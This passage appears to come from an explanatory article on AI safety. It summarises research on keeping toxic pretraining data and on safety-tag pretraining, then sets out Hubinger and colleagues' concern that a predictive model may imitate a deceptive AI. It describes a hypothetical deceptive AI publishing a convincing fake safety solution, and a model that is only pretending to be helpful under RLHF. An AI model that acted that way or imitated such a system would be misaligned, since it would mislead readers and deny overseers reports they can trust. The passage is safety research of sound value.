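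Keeping some bad examples in the training data may be better than removing them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on some toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards, although too much toxic text could weaken this benefit. Developers can also use the label for bad text to steer the model away from writing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag at random places in unsafe training passages. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and avoids those after which the model is likely to produce the tag. The model's knowledge of bad text then helps to prevent it, but only if the developer controls how the model generates text, because someone with a copy of the model could leave out the program.

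### What a request for exceptional work implies

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, raises a more speculative concern about models that predict text by inferring what could have produced it. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. A model prompted for exceptional work may likewise infer that the author is an AI system, and imitate that system. In one small example, an OpenAI model ended an essay on the future of AI with the words "This article was written by an AI writer."

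Imitating a dangerous AI system is itself dangerous. Suppose someone asks a model for a complete solution to the problem of making powerful AI safe, published next year. The model might assign a 1 in a million chance to people producing one, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to a deceptive AI already existing and publishing a convincing fake. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule makes the fake about 99% likely, given that an apparent solution was published. The model could mislead readers even if it is less capable than the AI it imitates, because a rough guess at what a manipulative system would write may be enough.

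Hubinger and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- Ask for less. A request for work that people could plausibly have done gives the model little reason to suspect another author. They accept that conditioning alone can't safely produce work beyond the reach of any conceivable human society.
- Describe a world in which powerful AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips. This can't lower the probability that a deceptive AI already exists and has faked the evidence.
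- Split a large problem into parts that people could plausibly solve, and run the requests separately. Each request is less suspicious, but more requests give more chances of a bad answer.
- Remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only human authors. Any text that slips through weakens the lesson, and a deceptive AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
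- Accept only answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. They doubt that this would cover much of what people want from a powerful AI.

Despite these problems, they consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. The concern also applies much less to a model trained from scratch on a narrow task. For example, a Decision Transformer trained only on recordings of Breakout has no basis for inferring who played them.

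Switching to RLHF wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. If RLHF with a KL penalty also produces a conditioned predictor, the reward sets the condition indirectly, and the developer can't be sure what that condition is. A model trained to be helpful might predict a helpful AI or one that is pretending to be helpful, and both could earn the same reward. When the condition is written in a prompt, the developer can at least read it.
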